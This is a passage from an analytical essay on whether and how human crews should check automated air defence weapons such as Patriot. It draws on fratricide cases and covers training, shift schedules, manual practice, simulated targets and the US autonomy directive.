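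A poor human check can do more harm than good. Suppose the software selects 1,000 targets during a long missile campaign, and five of them are friendly aircraft. The crew stops two of the five engagements. It also wrongly rejects 1 percent of the 995 real threats and approves another 1 percent too late. The check saves two aircraft but lets about 20 missiles through.

The result changes when many of the targets are friendly. If the software selects 20 targets and ten are friendly aircraft, a crew with the same abilities would save four of the aircraft, and the chance that it let even one missile through would be less than one in five. The case for removing the crew's check is therefore strongest when rockets are falling on an area closed to aircraft, and weakest when many friendly aircraft are flying, as over Iraq in 2003.

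### The reply

Critics answer that as failures become rarer, people are less prepared for those that remain. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots stalled the Airbus, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report a concern that Airbus's protective automation had made pilots too dependent on it, even as automation made air travel much safer. A weapon that handles every ordinary problem would similarly leave its crew with only the rare and unfamiliar ones.

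This is a strong objection to keeping an unpractised crew as the safeguard. It is a weaker objection to removing the crew's check completely, because the army would then no longer rely on the crew's skill. But the army would have to trust the software to handle the rare failures as well.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that every copy of a program can make the same mistake, whereas different people tend to make different ones. In 2003, he writes, Patriot's operators halted the weapon once they realised it was not working properly. A version that nobody could stop might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. Suppose ten jets with the same transponder fault pass a battery in one night, and the software would fire at all of them. A crew that misses the first error but then shuts the weapon down saves the other nine jets.

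People can also draw on knowledge that the software lacks. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. But he had minutes to think, and a single famous case, whether a success or a failure, is little evidence of how often people catch such errors.

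An advocate of automation could reply that a commander with a wider view and a dependable off switch could stop a weapon that has gone wrong, without anyone having to approve each shot. If both sides accept this, they disagree only about whether a person should check individual shots.

### A measurement both sides could accept

Settling that disagreement would require knowing how much a crew changes the outcome compared with the software alone. Testers could run the same simulated air battles with and without a crew and record how each decision turned out. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin sorted their participants' responses in a similar way.

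| | Crew lets the software's decision stand in time | Crew overrides it or acts too late |
|---|---|---|
| Software is right to fire | Interception goes ahead | A real threat may get through |
| Software is wrong to fire | Crew misses the error | Crew prevents a mistaken shot |

There is little public information about how many mistaken shots crews have prevented, or how many real threats got through because a crew hesitated. Without both numbers, neither side can show whether the crew's check does more good than harm.

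Measuring how often crews catch the software's errors would be expensive. If the software wrongly selects one target in 1,000, testers would need about 96,000 targets to estimate a crew's success rate to within 10 percentage points. They could add more errors to shorten the trial, but the crew would then learn to expect them. It would be better to give each of about 100 crews a single unannounced error during an otherwise ordinary week in the simulator. Testers would also have to count the real threats that each crew rejected or approved too late.

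The two sides could still disagree about how many missile strikes a nation should risk to save one friendly aircraft. But if crews caught almost none of the system's errors, their check would be hard to defend however either side weighed those losses. If crews caught most of the errors and rarely delayed a necessary shot, an army would need a reason other than safety to remove the check.

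## Training, crew rotation and manual practice

An army that found its crews catching too few of the automation's errors could try to improve their performance before removing their role in checking it. It could change their training, their shifts or how long they stay in the job, have them practise without the automation, or show them simulated targets. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, but more often on pilots, students and baggage screeners than on air defence crews.

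### Training for faults nobody has rehearsed

Bainbridge thought the right kind of simulator depended on the skill being taught. A primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast, accurate reactions need a realistic one. Still pictures can teach people to recognise some faults, but faults that appear only as changes over time need moving displays. Learning to judge a Patriot track often needs moving displays too, since a jet and a missile may briefly share a height and speed and then follow different paths.

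Learning to recognise familiar faults does not prepare people for unknown ones, so Bainbridge recommended also teaching general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. A Patriot crew might learn to compare a track's label with its recent height and speed, check with a post that has a different radar, and find out what the weapon will do if nobody acts. Those steps could expose a false missile, a broken transponder or a fault that no instructor has thought of.

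If an instructor announces a false-missile drill, the crew already knows that something is wrong and what it is, so it practises the response but not noticing or diagnosing the problem. In a 2013 study, Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots regularly rehearse. The pilots responded correctly when the emergencies came as they usually do in training, but when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot.

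Adding surprises to training helps only until trainees learn to expect them. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) warned that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to "game" it. They also expected future anomalies to differ from those of 2003, so memorising the 2003 anomalies would not be enough.

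Two simulator experiments suggest that less predictable training works better. In 2018, Landman and colleagues taught two groups of pilots to handle aircraft control problems. The group that practised on varied problems in an unpredictable order later coped better with a surprise. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated process plant with a decision aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the evidence behind its advice.

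Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts also suffer from automation bias and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. Training may still reduce the bias, but the review is a reason to doubt the Patriot soldiers' belief that warnings during their training had protected them.

### The Army laboratory's advice

Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to master routine air battles before moving on to confusing ones. For the first stage, they advised analysing the job as it now exists, writing scenarios that require particular decisions, and grading trainees on the whole job. Under the existing standards, they wrote, a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. The second stage would keep crews together and give them ambiguous situations in which they could fail, learn why and try again.

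Both stages depend on an expert who watches closely and explains why each decision was good or bad. In much of the unit training that Hawley and colleagues observed, crews ran through scenarios without such supervision. They could therefore repeat a mistake many times and become more confident in it.

This kind of training takes longer. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that people need at least 5,000 hours of practice to reach entry-level expertise in a complex skill. At the time, an American soldier could qualify as a Patriot tactical control officer in about eight months or as an assistant in about nine. More than half of the assistant's 19-week course covered maintenance. At 40 hours a week, that left fewer than 380 hours to train for air battles, or less than 8 percent of the estimated 5,000.

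An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months to qualify for the same post, and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40 months. At the controllers' academy, each trainee in a practical session had roughly two instructors, one to coach and one to check skills.

American preparation looks short in those comparisons, but they do not show how much longer it should be. The Israeli figure includes officer courses and service in a unit, and Hawley and colleagues had no data on whether Israeli crews caught more errors. The 5,000-hour estimate is also doubtful as a general rule. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled research on deliberate practice in 2014 and found that it explained 26 percent of the differences in performance at games such as chess, but less than 1 percent in professions. Crews may gain little from more hours at a console unless those hours include useful cases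 and feedback.

Hawley and colleagues left open whether recruits should first learn on a less automated system. They cite the psychologist Gary Klein's argument that software that filters information can prevent novices from learning the patterns experts use. In a fairly cheap trial, half of a class could spend its first weeks identifying simulated tracks from height, speed and heading, with the computer's labels hidden, and then take the same tests as the other half.

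### The seven proposals of 2019

Drzymala and colleagues ended their study of Patriot crews with seven proposals. They based these on interviews and earlier research, and did not test them.

| Proposal | Expected benefit | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt standard measures of supervisory skill | Crews learn how well they decided as well as whether they hit the target | Crews may perform for the grader |
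| Teach why the system acts as it does | Operators can recognise and question an odd reading | They may forget theory that they never use |
| Teach early on how the crew, system and higher posts fit together | Operators know who may have better information | The arrangement may differ in the next theatre |
| Discuss the knock-on effects of decisions away from the console | Crews have time to think through consequences | Slow reasoning may not carry over to a 30-second decision |
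| Teach crew coordination | New crews spend less time learning by trial and error how to share work | A well-coordinated crew can still agree on a false label |
| Teach which data and messages give a crew its situation awareness | Operators notice what is missing | Evaluators may struggle to see whether it worked |
| Train people in one another's roles before deployment | They can cover a second job when necessary | They have less time to master their own |

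The proposal on coordination has some experimental support from air defence. In 1999, Entin and Serfaty trained teams of naval officers to change how they worked together as stress rose, and those teams did better in a simulated warship's combat information centre than teams without the training. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Navy had also concluded from its research after the Vincennes shootdown that it should train whole teams and teach adaptive decision-making.

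Without the first proposal, it would be hard to tell whether the other six had worked. The usual measures of success in a Patriot exercise are outcomes, such as destroying the missile or avoiding a fratricide. A crew can get a good outcome by luck, for example by approving every target in an exercise where every label happens to be right. A better measure would record whether the crew checked the doubtful tracks, what evidence it used and how long it took.

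### Watches, breaks and sleep

A well-trained operator can still miss things when he is tired or has watched for too long. In the laboratory, short rests largely prevented this decline in detection, but Patriot operators typically serve for 12 to 24 hours at a time. By contrast, European Union rules normally limit airport X-ray screeners to 20 minutes of looking at images, after which they must do something else for at least 10.

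Three qualified people could keep two Patriot consoles covered on that pattern. Hawley and colleagues report that Israeli crews on alert had three officers, but do not say whether the officers took turns. An American crew also has three members, but its communications operator would have to qualify at the consoles and hand his own job to someone else.

Every break also requires a handover. If missile operators do badly in their first five minutes, as the air traffic controllers in the 1959 experiment did, changing the person at a console every 30 minutes would produce 48 handovers and four hours of weaker watching a day. Changing every two hours would reduce those four hours to one, but each operator would watch for longer without a rest. The best interval depends on whether handovers or longer watches reduce performance more, and no measurements for missile crews seem to have been published.

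Replacing one operator at a time would leave someone at the consoles who knows the situation. Each new operator could also arrive early, as the plant operators Bainbridge described did. A half-hour overlap for each 12-hour watch would add about 4 percent to the hours an army has to staff.

Breaks cannot make up for lost sleep. A 12-hour watch leaves time for a full night's sleep if other duties do not fill the remaining 12 hours, but an operator on a 24-hour watch can get that much sleep only if someone takes over for part of it. Regular hours also matter. A person who works five hours and rests for ten is on a 15-hour cycle, so he has to sleep at a different time each day.

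Better schedules usually need more people. Two people covering one console around the clock in 12-hour shifts each work 84 hours a week. Limiting each person to 48 hours would take three and a half people per console. Predator crews remained exhausted after the Air Force changed their shifts, and a new schedule would probably do little for Patriot crews if the Army had no extra people to staff it.

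### Keeping experts at the console

The Army also moves soldiers between jobs every few years, often before they become experts. Longer assignments would give operators more time to learn and let the Army train each one for longer without having more people in training at once.

In a force of steady size, the number of trainees per qualified operator equals the training time divided by the time operators stay afterwards. If training takes 9 months and operators stay for 18, the Army needs one trainee for every two operators. If training takes 31 months and operators stay for 62, the ratio is the same, but their average experience since qualifying would be 31 months instead of 9.

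Hawley and colleagues suggest copying Army aviation, where warrant officers can stay in the cockpit for a whole career and gain rank and respect for their expertise. Patriot already has warrant officers as technical specialists, so the Army would need to keep more of them, or soldiers with similar careers, at the consoles. It would then have fewer experienced people for staff jobs and would have to promote soldiers who stay at the consoles.

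Longer assignments can also fail. Someone who spends five years watching a mostly empty screen may become bored or burn out, and will not improve much without practice cases. If soldiers expect endless deployments, more of them may leave the Army.

### Where manual practice helps

Airlines have faced the question of manual practice for longer than most drone units. In 2013 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to include hand flying in ordinary flights and training, as Gan and Gan recount. In 2016 government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at hand flying, and was poorly placed to find out how often they did it.

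American rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators, whose work is closer to a missile crew's, have stricter requirements. They must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. They also take an operating test and practise certain abnormal events every year.

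A minimum practice requirement for Patriot crews would have to count difficult decisions, since a soldier can sit through five quiet shifts without making any. According to Hawley and colleagues, Israel's Patriot force regularly gave qualified operators practical exams and automatically took anyone who failed off alert duty.

A rule that counts drone pilots' landings preserves their manual skill only if they make some of those landings by hand. The report on the Kanoya crash does not give the number of landings made by hand.

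Manual practice in calm conditions may also give false reassurance. Barnett and Holmquist's *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers* cites a 1991 finding that airline pilots returned to manual control easily in routine flight but made many errors in abnormal situations. Crews therefore need to practise takeovers with the faults and distractions that would make a takeover necessary.

Some weapons do not allow a useful takeover at all.

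| Situation | Is manual operation a real fallback? | What the crew most needs to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Large drone with a working link | Usually, including for landing | Hand flying, faults and lost links |
| Small attack drone after jamming has cut the link | No | Choosing the target and cancelling a bad lock early |
| Air defence against a few slow aircraft | Often | Identifying and choosing targets without the computer's advice |
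| Air defence against ballistic missiles | No, there is too little time | Judging when to trust or stop the machine |
| Short-range gun against rockets or fast missiles | No | Deciding when to switch it on, and shutting it down quickly |

Russia's V2U drone is an extreme case. It can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without a radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Even a skilled pilot can't intervene once the drone is out of contact, so human skill can improve the attack only before launch, through the choice of area, time and permitted targets.

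Crews defending against ballistic missiles need what Hawley and colleagues call "situation-specific trust". They rely on the machine in conditions where it has worked well and become suspicious where it tends to fail. An operator might accept the machine's missile label when several radars have followed the track from enemy territory, but question the label when a single battery reports the track during heavy radar interference.

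To learn this, crews need to know where the weapon fails. The Army would have to test the software beyond its normal limits and tell operators the results, including any that were embarrassing or useful to an enemy. Hawley and colleagues were not sure that even well-prepared operators could make these judgements reliably. Crews would also have no warning of faults that the tests did not reveal.

### Simulated targets on live consoles

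Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, so to keep them in practice, software occasionally inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. As soon as the screener reports the image or lets the bag pass, the software shows him that it was a test. The airport also learns how many of these images he misses.

The method addresses the tendency of searchers to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching simulated bags missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only one bag in 100 did. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in 125 newly trained American airport screeners. After a block of images in which half contained threats, with feedback on every answer, the screeners did better on a new block in which threats were rare.

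Part of that improvement came from a greater readiness to report a threat. At an airport, the extra false alarms lead to more bag searches, and staff can stop the belt while they look. A missile crew that becomes readier to reject the computer's labels may reject a real missile. The crew would need practice on correctly labelled threats as well as false ones, with penalties for both kinds of error.

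The greater danger is that people will mistake practice for an attack. In November 1979, exercise data showing a large Soviet missile strike appeared on live screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. Officers checked it against satellite and radar data and found within minutes that there was no attack. In January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii thought a drill was a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction.

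People can also mistake a real attack for practice. On 11 September 2001, when air traffic controllers reported a hijacked airliner, someone at the military's air defence centre asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" A Patriot operator with 30 seconds to make a decision could lose 10 of them to that question.

An army could reduce the risk by marking simulated targets, but then the operator would know he was being tested. It could also block launches during practice, but a real attack might begin before someone removed the block. The safest arrangement is probably a separate simulator next to the live post, which operators use in turn while a qualified colleague covers their console. Operators would know they were practising, which would make the exercise less realistic, but they would not know which target labels were wrong.

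Suppose each operator practises for 30 minutes in every 12-hour watch. If he used the live console, about one attack in 24 would arrive during practice if attacks came at random, and more if the enemy learned the schedule. With a separate simulator, the main drawback would be the use of a colleague's time.

At three minutes per case, an operator would complete ten practice cases each watch. After 180 watches, or about a year at one watch every two days, he would have spent 90 hours judging 1,800 cases. If one label in five was wrong, he would have seen 360 errors. Among 1,800 real tracks with one error per 1,000, he would expect to see about two.

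Writing enough cases would take a lot of work. If short cases, like full scenarios, stop being useful after about three uses, the programme would need 600 different ones. Software could vary the height, speed, route and radio messages, but an expert would have to check that the results were plausible. If the variations followed an obvious pattern, operators would learn the pattern instead of how to judge a track.

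### What the rules require

The main American policy on automated weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). That version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to have been published, so the 2023 version is probably still in force in December 2026.

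The directive requires the armed services to establish training, doctrine and procedures for each automated or partly automated weapon. It makes one Pentagon official responsible for training policy for individuals and units. The services must also certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and how to use it. Weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or very large attacks are exempt from the directive's special senior review if people supervise them, but the training requirement still applies.

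The directive sets no minimum number of practice hours or pass mark for operators, though it makes another official responsible for minimum standards of risk and reliability for the machine's performance. The services must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has no formal definition, as Just Security points out. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That is reasonable for a policy covering many different weapons, but a Patriot unit needs a more specific standard to train and test against.

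Patriot units evaluate their own crews, and the Pentagon's test office has repeatedly reported that training for the weapon falls short. But in 2019 Drzymala and colleagues still saw a need for standard measures of supervisory skill, and there seem to be no public figures on how often crews catch the software's errors.

The simulator programme could help to fill this gap. With 360 wrong labels a year, the Army could estimate each operator's success rate to within about 5 percentage points, and compare operators who had different training, watches or experience. The estimates would probably be too high, because people watch more carefully when they know that some labels are wrong. The Army could measure this effect with a few unannounced tests in long, otherwise uneventful exercises.
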